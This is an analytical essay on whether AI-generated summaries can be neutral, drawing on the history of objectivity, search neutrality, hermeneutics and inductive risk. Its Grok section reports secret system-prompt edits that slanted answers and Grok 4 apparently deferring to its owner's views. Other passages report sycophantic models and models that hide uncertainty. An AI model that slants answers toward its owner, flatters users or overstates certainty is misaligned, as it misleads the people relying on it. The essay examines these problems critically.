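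The test gives no guidance when a patient's sex affects what the facts mean. Rickman had to exclude notes that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because changing the person's sex would have changed the situation. *EQUITRIAGE* leaves out complaints related to pregnancy and the prostate for the same reason. Equal treatment also doesn't make a summary good. A model that left out every patient's falls would pass, and it would take someone who knows about care to object.

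### Intended or not, wanted or not

Naming a standard makes it possible to say that a summary deviates from it. Whether anyone should mind the slant depends partly on whether somebody intended it and whether the people it affects want it.

| | Wanted by those affected | Unwanted by those affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | A summary for a defence lawyer that picks out the weak points in the prosecution's evidence | An owner's undisclosed instruction to slant a chatbot's answers |
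| **Unintended** | A model's helpful habit, which nobody planned, of giving a date for everything a public body promises | Care summaries that describe the same needs differently for men and women |

The two examples in the "wanted" column are hypothetical. The lawyer needs a one-sided reading of the evidence. With the habit of giving dates, Summary A would have included the hotel's opening date. Council staff seeking support for the closure might have liked that habit less, so "those affected" may not agree.

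The same text can also move from one cell to another. If a clerk gave the jury the defence lawyer's summary as a neutral account of the case, its point of view would become unwanted. People can also be responsible for bias they did not intend. Prisma Labs released an app that was likely to produce sexualised portraits, whether or not it wanted them.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and it replies to posts on his social network, X. The instructions in its system prompt were the subject of several public disputes in 2025. In February, according to PolitiFact, X users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's answers about who spreads misinformation so that it would not name Musk. On May 14, another change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted.

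xAI blamed unauthorised changes on both occasions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the May change had got around the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and began publishing the instructions. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) described this as a first for a leading AI company.

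In July xAI deliberately and publicly changed Grok's instructions. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and the new instructions told it to assume that some information from the media is biased, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* notes that some of the changes directly followed Musk's complaints. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of the instructions. By July 11, according to the results quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025), the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. But answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, which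 suggests that even an owner who openly wants a slant may not get the one he asked for.

The same month, users who asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject found that it searched for Musk's posts before answering. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views before it answers* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model had inferred on its own that it should agree with the company or with Musk. xAI added an instruction that answers "must stem from your independent analysis". If the explanation is right, this slant towards the owner's opinions belongs in the table's unintended row.

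None of these episodes is a proven case of an owner secretly ordering a slant. xAI says that people without permission made the secret changes, and the instructions that followed Musk's complaints were public. But publishing instructions may not have ended the problem. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 election races. The researchers noticed extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some queries. Those instructions may not explain the result, since Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access. Its searches and sources seem to have had a strong influence.

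### Telling a chosen viewpoint from a bias

The defence lawyer and the person who reads a Grok reply on X may both be reading a deliberately slanted text. One difference is that the lawyer asked for the slant, whereas xAI chose it for its users.

It also matters who can see the slant. The lawyer knows that the summary is one-sided and can allow for that. Since May 2025 Grok's users have been able to look up its published instructions, but most people who see a reply in a thread probably won't. Nobody could have found Gemma's unequal descriptions by reading its instructions. A care manager who has only one summary of Mrs Smith's needs can't tell that the same notes about a Mr Smith would have produced a more serious one.

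It also matters who an error harms. If the lawyer's summary omits a damaging witness, the client may go to prison, but the lawyer is acting for the client and has a duty to read the whole file. If a summary about an older woman plays down her illness, she may wait longer for care, and nobody acting for her asked for that version.

Finally, people differ in how much they can do about a slant. The lawyer can then ask for the prosecution's best case. A Grok user can ask for the other side's arguments or switch to another chatbot, but cannot edit xAI's instructions. The woman who needs care can do nothing about a difference she doesn't know exists, though her council could replace Gemma with Llama 3.

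Here, "intended subjectivity" means a slant that passes all four tests, a point of view that someone has chosen for a system on purpose and that the people relying on it can recognise and replace. The tests do not carry equal weight. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to summarise tenants' applications and to stress anything that suggests an applicant was born abroad. The landlord chose the slant and can see and change it. The applicants can do none of these things, and they are the ones who lose a home. A user's choice justifies a slant only if the harm falls mainly on that user, or on someone the user properly represents. The applicants' complaint is about injustice, the standard Edenberg and Wood wanted, and it would be just as strong if the landlord announced the policy publicly.

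Summary A does badly on every test. The council's staff chose its slant, the residents who read it cannot see the instruction behind it, and only the council can change it. The people who sleep at Dock Street are harmed most if the town believes the new rooms will be ready when the shelter closes.

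## How expectations of neutrality changed from rule-based programs to generative models

Some residents of Eastmere might accept a summary from a computer but distrust the same words signed by the council leader. People expected machines to be impartial long before machines could write, for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

### Machines without a will

In *The Image of Objectivity*, Daston and Galison (1992) trace part of this expectation to scientific atlases, the picture books that taught anatomists, botanists and astronomers what to look for. Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose typical or ideal specimens, corrected their flaws, and took pride in the judgement this required. In the later nineteenth century, many scientists came to see this judgement as a temptation to make specimens fit a favourite theory, so they turned to photographs, tracings and self-recording instruments.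 Machines could not favour a theory, and so offered what Daston and Galison call "freedom from will".

They call this ideal mechanical objectivity. It required people not to alter the image, even if the result looked less like the object. Early photographs were black and white, often blurred, and less lifelike than many paintings. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of human organs in 1927, left torn edges of tissue in the pictures to show that nobody had improved them. Alexander Bruce left the labels off the plates in a 1901 atlas of the spinal cord, although they would have helped readers.

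Somebody still had to choose the specimen and the viewpoint, and Daston and Galison conclude that no device ever removed judgement from the atlases. They also warn against confusing mechanical objectivity with the view from nowhere, since a photograph always shows its subject from one position.

A similar ideal took hold in public administration. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) explains it as a response to distrust. A tax authority could let wise officials decide what each person owes, but people would soon suspect the officials of abusing their power, so the authority writes detailed rules instead. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that the public needed accountants to interpret them, but regulators wanted standard categories and largely got them.

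Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936 the law required it to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before building could begin. A few years later the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the job to the Corps if flood control would bring more benefit, and to the Bureau if irrigation would. The agencies measured benefits differently, and their methods gave contradictory answers. The fight lasted more than a decade and persuaded officials that they needed uniform methods.

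People trusted calculation because it seemed to leave no particular person in charge of the answer. Calculation is a reasonable protection against an official who holds a grudge or wants to help a friend. It provides something like neutrality of aim and procedure in each case, but it doesn't ensure that the effects are neutral, because whoever writes the formula has already decided what counts as a benefit.

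### Programs that critics could audit

Rule-based software carried the idea further. Eastmere's shelter, for example, might allocate beds with a program that gives applicants three points if they slept outside last night, two if they are ill and one if they have lived in the town for a year. Anyone could recalculate an applicant's score, and a newcomer could read the residence rule and object to it.

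Many later scoring systems learned their formulas from past cases, which made the formulas harder to read. But the systems still produced a score or decision that critics could compare with a law or what happened afterwards. Critics of COMPAS, software that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, could count how many Black and white defendants it wrongly rated as likely to reoffend, without knowing how it worked.

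An audit like this can't settle every question about a score. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) describes software that sorts children in foster care by their risk of abuse if they return to their families. A child with an estimated risk of 15% counts as high risk if the threshold is 10%, but not if it is 20%. The aim of finding the children at high risk doesn't determine which threshold to use.

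Combining two aims creates a similar problem. American courts that decide whether to hold a defendant before trial consider both the risk of a new crime and the risk that the defendant will fail to appear. One defendant might have risks of 30% and 10%, and another 26% and 16%. If the software weights the two risks equally, the defendants score 20 and 21, so the second ranks as riskier. If the risk of a new crime gets 70% of the weight, they score 24 and 23, so the first does. The developer would still have to choose the weights even if the predictions were better. The weights are numbers, though, so a court can demand to see them and a defence lawyer can dispute them.

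### The search neutrality dispute

Search engines were harder to judge, because no later event shows whether a ranking was right. Adam and Shivaun Raff started Foundem, a British price-comparison website, in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s, though it stayed near the top on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines. The Raffs began campaigning for "search neutrality", the principle that results should depend on relevance alone.

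Some supporters of search neutrality compared it with net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Pasquale, a law professor, argued in testimony to Congress that search companies should accept the kind of duties they wanted to impose on telecommunications firms. *Search Neutrality ≠ Net Neutrality* (2009) rejected the analogy.

Grimmelmann (2010), in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality*, examined eight meanings campaigners had given the term and found none that would lead to sensible regulation. A search engine has to guess what its users want, and users want different things, whereas a regulator needs one objective standard. In a 2011 summary of the chapter, Grimmelmann argued that treating all websites equally makes no sense, because people use search engines to tell websites apart. The summary also argued that relevance is too vague for a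 regulator to enforce, and that a duty to return only "good" results would let someone else decide what users may see.

Phillips-Brown also concludes that search neutrality is impossible, but by a different argument, which counts a search engine as neutral only if no value except relevance affects its ranking. Relevance has several dimensions. One web page might explain in detail how hurricanes form and mention Hortense, a hurricane few people remember, while another might be brief but discuss Katrina, which many people have heard of. A user's purpose may show which page is more relevant, but a child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no definite purpose. The designers must then weigh detail against the storm's prominence using some value other than relevance. A chatbot's developers face the same problem when a user types only "Summarise this".

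The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie argued that disputes over bias in search have no solid basis, since there is no unbiased judgement of relevance. Phillips-Brown replies that some comparisons are clear. For example, pages about the basketball player LeBron James are more relevant to a search for his name than a philosopher's academic website is. A company that ranks a less relevant page higher to make money lets profit override relevance, which it could have avoided. When neither page is more relevant overall, some outside value has to supplement relevance, and people can only argue about which value that should be.

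The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion for unfairly favouring its own shopping service over competitors, including Foundem. That complaint did not depend on defining a perfectly neutral ranking. Grimmelmann accepted that search engines raise legitimate antitrust questions.

Phillips-Brown thinks that companies can achieve "local" neutrality, which excludes only one kind of value, such as political values. Even this may not satisfy everyone. If a search engine weights prominence heavily, a little-known political party will rank low although nobody meant to harm it. The party can fairly complain, since the company could have chosen other weights that served relevance equally well.

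Lawyers also disagreed about whether a search engine is a passive conduit for other people's speech or an editor with opinions. In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann preferred to see it as an adviser that helps users reach their own goals. That comparison fits even better now that search engines write answers.

### From a list of links to one reply

A search for "Dock Street shelter" once produced a list of links, perhaps with the council's press release first and the local newspaper's article second. That order favoured the council, but readers could still see the article listed under the newspaper's name. A chatbot combines the two accounts into one paragraph. Even if it links to both, a reader who doesn't click sees neither in its original wording.

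The change also made complaints harder to prove. The Raffs could say exactly how far Foundem had fallen and compare that with its position on other search engines. If a summary leaves out the distance to the next shelter, the people who sleep at Dock Street have no ranking to point to and have to argue that the distance mattered more than something the summary included.

Kommers and colleagues argue that the usual tests of AI systems assume a task has one correct solution, which interpretive tasks lack. For instance, people have good grounds for reading Andy Warhol's soup cans as either a criticism or a celebration of consumerism, so evaluators can't mark either reading right or wrong. They would instead have to ask what assumptions support a reading and whether it suits the context. Checks for false statements and tests that swap a patient's sex still work on generated text, but they cover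 only part of what a summary does.

Readers also respond to a chatbot's text as if someone were speaking to them. Murray-Rust and colleagues call the result "assertion without asserter", because nobody answers for the statement as a human speaker would. They think people give language models more credibility than the models deserve, which they attribute to the objectivity people associate with machines, the conversational format, the standing of the companies and the cultural association of AI with whiteness. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) adds that chatbots often present their replies as summaries of existing views, and that they lack the signs of race, gender and class that people notice in a human adviser.

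The older trust in calculation was justified because the calculations could be inspected. The Corps of Engineers had to show its calculations, and its opponents could attack them. A chatbot may benefit from the same trust even though most readers cannot inspect how it produced its answer.

Some people now hope that language models can offer a view from everywhere, which is more ambitious than having no point of view. Murray-Rust and colleagues discuss an argument by Neuman that the models contain representations of many social identities and so offer a "moral standpoint unavailable to individual human reasoners". They reply that particular people's choices have still shaped any such view. That seems right about any particular answer, since a model may be able to write from a hundred positions, but a two-sentence summary has room for very few.

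### Whether people see AI text as more objective

In a survey reported in Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025), 54% of people trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias, while 45% trusted other people not to. The question was about AI in general, not written answers. Research by Li, reviewed in *Irresponsible Counselors*, may explain the difference. Li found that people think self-interest and bad intentions affect algorithmic decisions less than human ones. This perception resembles the "freedom from will" that scientists once admired in cameras.

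Believing that a writer is unbiased is different from trusting what it writes. In the experiment reported in *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, people trusted human journalists more than AI journalists but thought the AI journalists were less biased.

In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a reputation for neutrality would attract readers. They showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts with news headlines. Each post carried the name of Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News", and some also named a human or an AI as the author. For each pair, participants chose the headline they trusted more and the one they would rather read. They rated AI news as badly as news from the other political side, although the researchers had expected them to prefer it, and they strongly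 preferred outlets that shared their politics. The results were much the same for divisive and less divisive subjects, and regardless of what participants already thought about AI.

This is good evidence that an "AI" label does not make news attractive to partisans. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because participants judged headlines from an unfamiliar outlet, whereas a chatbot's user has chosen to ask it a question. Participants also judged trust and interest rather than impartiality, so some may have thought AI news impartial but unreliable.

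People who use a chatbot can mistake agreement for objectivity. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of AI systems that tend to side with their users, searched participants' comments for mentions of objectivity. One participant praised "helpful guidance free from bias", and another found a response "both validating and eye opening" and said it took an objective perspective. Such impressions can matter even when the facts are right. In a study described by Dolan (2026) in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, accurate AI summaries of history shifted readers' opinions.

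### Deterministic does not mean neutral

The history of trust in rules makes it easy to mistake consistency for neutrality. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, so nobody can make an exception for a friend, but a fixed rule can still favour the same side every time. A program that answered every question about the Eastmere vote with Summary A, for example, would be consistent even if Summary A favoured one side.

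Developers can make a language model nearly deterministic by having the software always pick the most probable next token. This makes its answers easier to reproduce and audit, but any slant in them will also recur.

Variation doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Suppose a left-leaning answer scores −1 and a right-leaning answer scores +1. A model that leans left in half its runs and right in the other half has an average score of 0, but anyone who asks it once gets a slanted answer. Similarly, a program that tossed a coin between Summary A and Summary B would leave average support for the closure at 50.5%, halfway between 58% and 43%. That is almost exactly the 50% support before anyone read a summary, although no resident would have seen a balanced one. An auditor has to run such a program many times and look at the individual answers as well as their average.

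Choosing at random also requires deciding what to choose among. Phillips-Brown imagines a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. It can be neutral between the candidates or between the parties, but not both. If each candidate is equally likely to be chosen, the newspaper has a two-in-three chance of picking a Republican. If it tosses a coin between the parties first, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican one in eight.

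The same choice would arise with a random summariser of the Eastmere report. Apart from the vote, four facts support closure (the failed inspections, the repair bill, the hotel rooms and the leader's remark) and three count against it (the nearly full beds, the 14 miles and the residents' speeches). If the program adds two of these seven facts at random, there are 21 possible pairs. Six contain only facts for closure, three contain only facts against it, and twelve contain one of each. The program would therefore write one-sided summaries in favour of closure twice as often as one-sided summaries against it, even though every fact has the same chance of being chosen.

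Drawing one fact from each side would prevent that. But each fact against closure would then appear in a third of the summaries, and each fact for closure in only a quarter. Someone would also have to decide which side each fact supports. The hotel could go on either list, because it offers 25 rooms but does not open until June.

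## Does every interpretation take a stance?

Even a program that picked facts from the Eastmere report at random would depend on somebody's decision about how to list and group them. It is tempting to conclude that no summary can be neutral. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A summary leaves out part of its source.
2. By leaving things out, it ranks the contents of the source by importance.
3. How important something is depends on purposes and values that the source does not settle.
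4. The words of a summary often describe and evaluate at the same time.
5. So every summary takes an interpretive stance.
6. So no summary is neutral.

Taking an interpretive stance is not the same as favouring a side, so someone could accept line 5 and still reject line 6.

### Leaving out and ranking

The first premise is nearly true by definition, though it has exceptions. If a list records a hundred coin tosses that all came up heads, "a hundred heads" shortens the list without losing anything. Ordinary prose is rarely so repetitive, and nobody could reduce the eight facts about Dock Street to two sentences without dropping some.

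The second premise is also the working assumption of *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, which compared summaries of different lengths and checked that the longer ones mostly added to the shorter ones, as they should if a model has a stable order of priority. That order depended on more than how common a subject was. Only 26% of the clinical trial reports discussed adverse effects, but when a report did, they kept a steady place in the summaries.

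However, some omissions don't reflect a judgment about which facts matter more. A model's choices about what to include varied slightly from one run to the next, especially in longer summaries. The researchers suspect that each document has some less important facts that may or may not be included. An editor may also leave out an important fact, such as where Dock Street is, because readers already know it.

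An omission is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the summariser ranked the fact as less important. The difference matters if the complaint is about someone's aims, because leaving a fact out by chance doesn't show a wish to hide it, but it matters much less to a reader who needed the fact and has only the summary.

### Where importance comes from

The argument depends most on the third premise, and the best support for that premise comes from hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpretation. Its central idea, which Inwood (1998) describes in *Hermeneutics*, is the hermeneutic circle. We cannot understand a whole text without understanding its parts, or the parts without understanding the whole. The council leader's remark, "We have carried that building long enough", is an example. A reader who thinks the Eastmere report is mainly about money will connect the remark with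 the £900,000 repair bill, and will then see the report as even more about money. A reader who starts from the failed fire inspections can reason in the same circular way and reach a different interpretation.

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that readers cannot begin to make sense of a text without "prejudices", by which he meant judgements made in advance rather than hostility. He described understanding as a "fusion of horizons", in which the reader's background and the text together produce a meaning.

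Kommers and colleagues draw three challenges for AI from this tradition. Meaning is situated, so *Huckleberry Finn* means something different to readers today than it did to its first American readers. Meaning is also plural, because communities make sense of things through different frameworks, and one community may regard as its values what another calls bias. Finally, it is ambiguous, because a reader's background and a text can be connected in so many ways that nobody could work through them all to reach a definitive interpretation. On this account, someone offering a feminist or post-colonial reading makes the task manageable by deciding beforehand which connections to look for.

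Kommers and colleagues call generative systems "context machines" because they calculate what should come next from everything that came before. In current language models, a step called self-attention adjusts the numbers that represent each token based on the other tokens. Kommers and colleagues see the hermeneutic circle at work here, since the parts and the whole keep reshaping each other. The comparison is helpful, but it does not show that a model's interpretation is good, since a model that writes a terrible summary uses self-attention too. The mechanism does explain why the same program can give a fire officer and a tenant different summaries of one report.

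Inwood asks whether the presuppositions that readers bring make interpretation arbitrary. Gadamer thought that readers could test their prejudgements against the text and revise them. For example, a reader who expects the council leader's remark to be about unpaid rent can drop that idea after finding that the report never mentions rent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer (1900—2002)* lists the literary critic E. D. Hirsch among Gadamer's opponents. Hirsch held that a text means what its author meant by it, and that only its significance changes from reader to reader. If he was right, there is a correct answer about what the council leader meant, but not about whether the remark belongs in a summary of three facts, because that is a question about significance.

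A more practical objection to the third premise is that the user can supply what the text lacks. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, similarly argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what people think summaries are for. For the man who sleeps at Dock Street, the closing date and the distance to the next shelter clearly matter more than the leader's remark. Importance still depends on a purpose, but the purpose is the man's, and a summary can serve it well or badly. A stated purpose doesn't always settle everything, though, and some purposes are partisan, as when a user asks for the case for closure, which calls for a one-sided answer.

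People with opposed values may also agree about what matters, just as both sides in the survey by Stray and colleagues approved of the same balanced answers. If supporters and opponents of the closure would both put the vote first, putting it first favours neither side, even though the newspaper report does not label it the most important fact. Such agreement weakens the third premise but does not refute it, because it covers only the people someone thought to ask, and both sides may overlook the same thing, such as whether the hotel will admit people with dogs.

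### Words that describe and judge

Philosophers call words such as "cruel" and "brave" thick, because they both describe and judge an action. News reports often use them. A writer who calls a tax change a "reform" or an exemption a "loophole" tells readers what it is and what to think of it.

The usual remedy is to replace the judgement with the facts behind it. "The building failed its last two fire inspections" gives readers the evidence for "dangerous building" and lets them decide. Because this often works, the fourth premise is limited to "often". But plainer words can also mislead. If a guard strangled a prisoner, a report that the guard "placed both hands on the prisoner's neck" avoids the judgement but favours the guard.

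A sentence with no evaluative words can also leave much open to interpretation. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) examines statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which omit how many people benefit and by how much. Scientists often write this way, and language models frequently copy the style in summaries. Lay readers, scientists and models interpret such sentences differently, so a summariser that checks only for accuracy may tell two audiences different things.

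Sometimes the user's question contains the loaded word. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous words, which have several separate meanings, from vague ones, which have one meaning with unclear boundaries. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, whereas "tall" is vague. In 2023 a school district in Iowa had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. The district had not defined what counted as such a depiction, so the screening depended on ChatGPT's interpretation.

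Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn of "normative smuggling", in which a model replaces the user's criteria with its own and presents the result as neutral. An employer who asks for the most "qualified" applicants may receive a ranked list without learning how the software weighed experience against education. People also settle the meanings of words, but the researchers argue that courts and medical bodies do so through procedures that others can trace and appeal. They accept that a model must often choose one meaning to be useful, and object only when the choice does some harm, for example by hiding reasonable alternatives.

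### How firmly to state a finding

A summary of a single scientific result involves little selection and may use no thick words. A separate argument, about what philosophers call inductive risk, suggests that values still play a part. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, began by setting aside a weaker argument, that scientists make value judgements when they choose what to study. Defenders of value-free science replied that this choice comes before the science starts. A summariser can't give the same reply, because choosing what to include is a large part of summarising.

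Rudner's own argument was about accepting hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

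A little arithmetic shows how the required probability changes. Suppose that stating a claim firmly brings a benefit g if the claim is true and a cost c if it is false, while holding back brings neither. If the claim has probability p, stating it firmly has a positive expected value when pg > (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

p > c / (g + c)

If a mistake would do as much harm as a correct statement would do good, a writer can reasonably make the statement when it is more than 50% likely to be true. If a mistake would do 99 times as much harm, the probability must be above 99%. So if the evidence made each claim 95% likely, a writer could reasonably say "the buckles are sound" but not "the drug is safe", because a mistake about the drug could do far more harm.

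Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to the way scientists describe their data. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin, a toxic pollutant. A pathologist re-examined the slides of the female rats' livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven pathologists re-examined them in 1990 for the paper industry. The three evaluations produced different tumour counts from the same slides. The seven pathologists could not agree among themselves and settled cases by majority vote. Counting every borderline growth as cancer could lead to needlessly strict regulation, while counting none could harm public health. After the 1990 count, the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

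Douglas thought that values can properly help scientists decide how much evidence to demand, but that scientists may not believe whatever suits them. Wanting dioxin to be safe, for example, is not evidence that it is.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed that scientists report the probability of a hypothesis and leave the decision to accept it to whoever has to act. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The harm from a mistake depends on whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, so the scientist cannot calculate it from the hypothesis alone. On this view, a summariser should write "there is a 95% chance that the vaccine is safe" and let parents and vets decide whether that is high enough.

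Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the further hypothesis that the probability is 95%. That is not obviously right, because a skater can be fairly confident in the ice without first accepting a theory about how confident to be. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, contends that defenders of Rudner's conclusion, including Douglas, have failed to refute Jeffrey. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that an idealised reasoner would not have to make such value judgements.

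Jeffrey's advice is good for summaries when the source gives a probability, but many sources don't. A table of rat tumours also doesn't show how the pathologists dealt with borderline slides, so someone summarising the table can't recover those decisions.

Language models seem to follow the advice poorly. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models tend to put helpfulness and decisiveness ahead of expressing uncertainty. It also describes a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. People with a lot at stake have the most use for those probabilities.

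Inductive risk adds to the case for line 5, because it applies even to a single sentence that leaves nothing out. It supports line 6 less, because a writer who demands strong evidence before calling any drug safe has made a value judgement but has not sided with one manufacturer against another.

### From a stance to a side

Line 6 follows from line 5 only with the extra premise that every choice about what matters favours some party or view. People with a point of view can often treat others impartially. *Teaching political philosophy and academic neutrality* argues that university lecturers need not be neutral about politics but should be impartial. Stray and colleagues mention research on "insider-partial" mediators, who are close to a conflict but can sometimes help to settle it. A football referee is committed to the rules without supporting either team.

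Fisher and colleagues offer several arguments that would supply the missing premise for politics. One is that there is no neutral point on the political spectrum, because moderate views are positions too. In Iwasa's example, three citizens want −4, 1 and 6 units of something, and no amount is equally far from all three. Equal distance from everyone is a poor goal even when it is possible. Iwasa noted that the state could come closer to neutrality by providing 1,000 units. The distances would then be 1,004, 999 and 994, which are almost equal in proportion, but nobody wants anything like 1,000 units, and the absolute gap between the best-served and worst-served citizens would grow from 5 to 10.

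Tests suggest that language models have no fixed midpoint either. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each combination, a model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the other two sets. The language of the request accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in this neutral point, and the choice of model for 12%. Wording mattered even more, since 88% of all the variation, systematic or not, was among differently worded requests to the same model in the same language and on the same topic.

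Anyone who asks a model for "the neutral view" should therefore expect the answer to depend on how they ask. But the study doesn't show that neutral text is impossible. The models also wrote the opposing passages, so in some languages those passages may have shifted instead of the neutral ones. The researchers could not separate the effect of a language from the effect of their particular translations.

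The argument that the centre is itself a political position also doesn't apply to summarising. A model has to take a position on the political spectrum when it recommends a policy, but not when it reports a debate. "Keep the shelter open until June" is a moderate opinion, whereas "Some residents want the council to repair the shelter, and others want it closed in March" describes two opinions without adopting a third between them.

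Fisher and colleagues also argue that neutrality affirms particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry's version, that "there is no neutral justification for neutral political justification". This seems correct, since someone who thinks opponents deserve no hearing will regard even a fair account of their views as a concession. Yet it shows only that valuing neutrality is itself taking a stance. Someone who takes that stance can still treat opposing views fairly, just as a referee who wants a match to take place can still be fair to both teams.

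Fisher and colleagues point out that doing nothing can favour the stronger side, as in the quarrel between the two children. A chatbot's refusal to answer may therefore not be neutral in effect, but it doesn't follow that every possible answer would also favour the stronger side.

Fisher and colleagues add that intentions are hidden and consequences uncertain, so nobody can fully establish that an act was neutral. This limits what people can know about neutrality but doesn't make neutrality impossible. People can reduce the uncertainty, for example by publishing a system's instructions or surveying readers before and after they see a summary.

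### Four texts

The argument is easier to judge on particular texts, and it does not work equally well on all of them.

Suppose a table gives Eastmere's rainfall over ten years, in millimetres: 610, 640, 590, 700, 620, 660, 580, 720, 600 and 780. A user who asks for the average gets 650, which involves no values beyond the user's own interest in averages. If the user types "Summarise this" instead, an AI system might report that the last five years were on average 36 mm wetter than the first five, and that the final year was the wettest. Another accurate summary would report that six of the ten years were drier than average, including two of the last four. Someone campaigning for flood defences would prefer the first summary, and a councillor who doesn't want to pay for them would prefer the second. Both might accept "Rainfall averaged 650 mm a year and ranged from 580 to 780", which follows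 a common convention. It still takes a stance by leaving out the order of the years, but neither would have much reason to call it partisan.

Suppose the council's contract with the hotel says, "The owner shall make 25 rooms available by 1 June, or as soon as reasonably practicable thereafter." The summary "The owner must provide the rooms by 1 June" favours the council, and "The owner will provide rooms when practicable" favours the owner. A summariser can be neutral by keeping both the date and the exception, and by leaving the vague phrase "as soon as reasonably practicable" unchanged. Even in a dispute, both sides' lawyers would probably agree that these are the parts that matter.

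Whether a builders' strike excuses a delay until August depends on what "reasonably practicable" means. A model that simply answers "yes" has taken a side. It could instead set out what each party would argue, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give each argument. A judge who interprets the phrase has to give reasons and can be overturned by a higher court, while a model's answer has no such check. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that some judges have consulted language models on the "ordinary meaning" of legal terms.

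A disputed event is harder to describe neutrally. Suppose a council officer falls on the steps of Eastmere town hall during a protest. Two witnesses say a protester pushed her, and three say she slipped. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit that compared xAI's online encyclopedia with Wikipedia, used a definition of neutrality with eight requirements, including that an article should not state seriously contested claims as facts and should present all significant viewpoints in proportion. "A protester pushed an officer down the steps" and "An officer slipped" both break the rule against stating contested claims as facts, while a sentence that reports the fall and both accounts satisfies it.

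But the rules leave other choices open. Giving the number of witnesses suggests that she slipped, unless the summary adds that all three who say so were protesters. One sentence out of two is also a lot of space for one fall in a two-hour protest. Since there are clear sides here, researchers could at least ask both whether a summary was fair. They would probably find that some versions were much fairer than others and that none satisfied everyone.

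The claim that every interpretation takes a stance is most convincing for poems. In Robert Frost's "The Road Not Taken", a traveller chooses between two roads and predicts that he will one day say he took the less travelled one, and that it made all the difference. Many readers take the poem as praise for independence. Others point to an earlier line, which says the roads were worn "really about the same", and conclude that the traveller will be fooling himself. Each group interprets the whole poem through one part of it. A summariser could describe only the events, in which a man reaches a fork, takes one road and imagines talking about it later. That summary would be accurate, but it would leave out most of what people want to know about the poem.

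Kommers and colleagues say that resolving all of a poem's ambiguities removes much of its richness. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a similar complaint about a Khan Academy chatbot that explained the green light in *The Great Gatsby* to students. Speaking as Gatsby, it said the light "represents my yearning for the past and my hope to reunite with Daisy". A character can reasonably have a fixed view of his own symbol, but students who stop there miss the chance to work out other meanings. That is a loss to their education, but it has little to do with neutrality, since no party to a dispute gains from it.

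### The conclusion that survives

A summary takes a stance whenever the source and the request together leave open what matters or what the words mean. This is true of nearly every summary of ordinary prose, including careful ones, but not of an average of ten rainfall figures given to a user who asked for the average.

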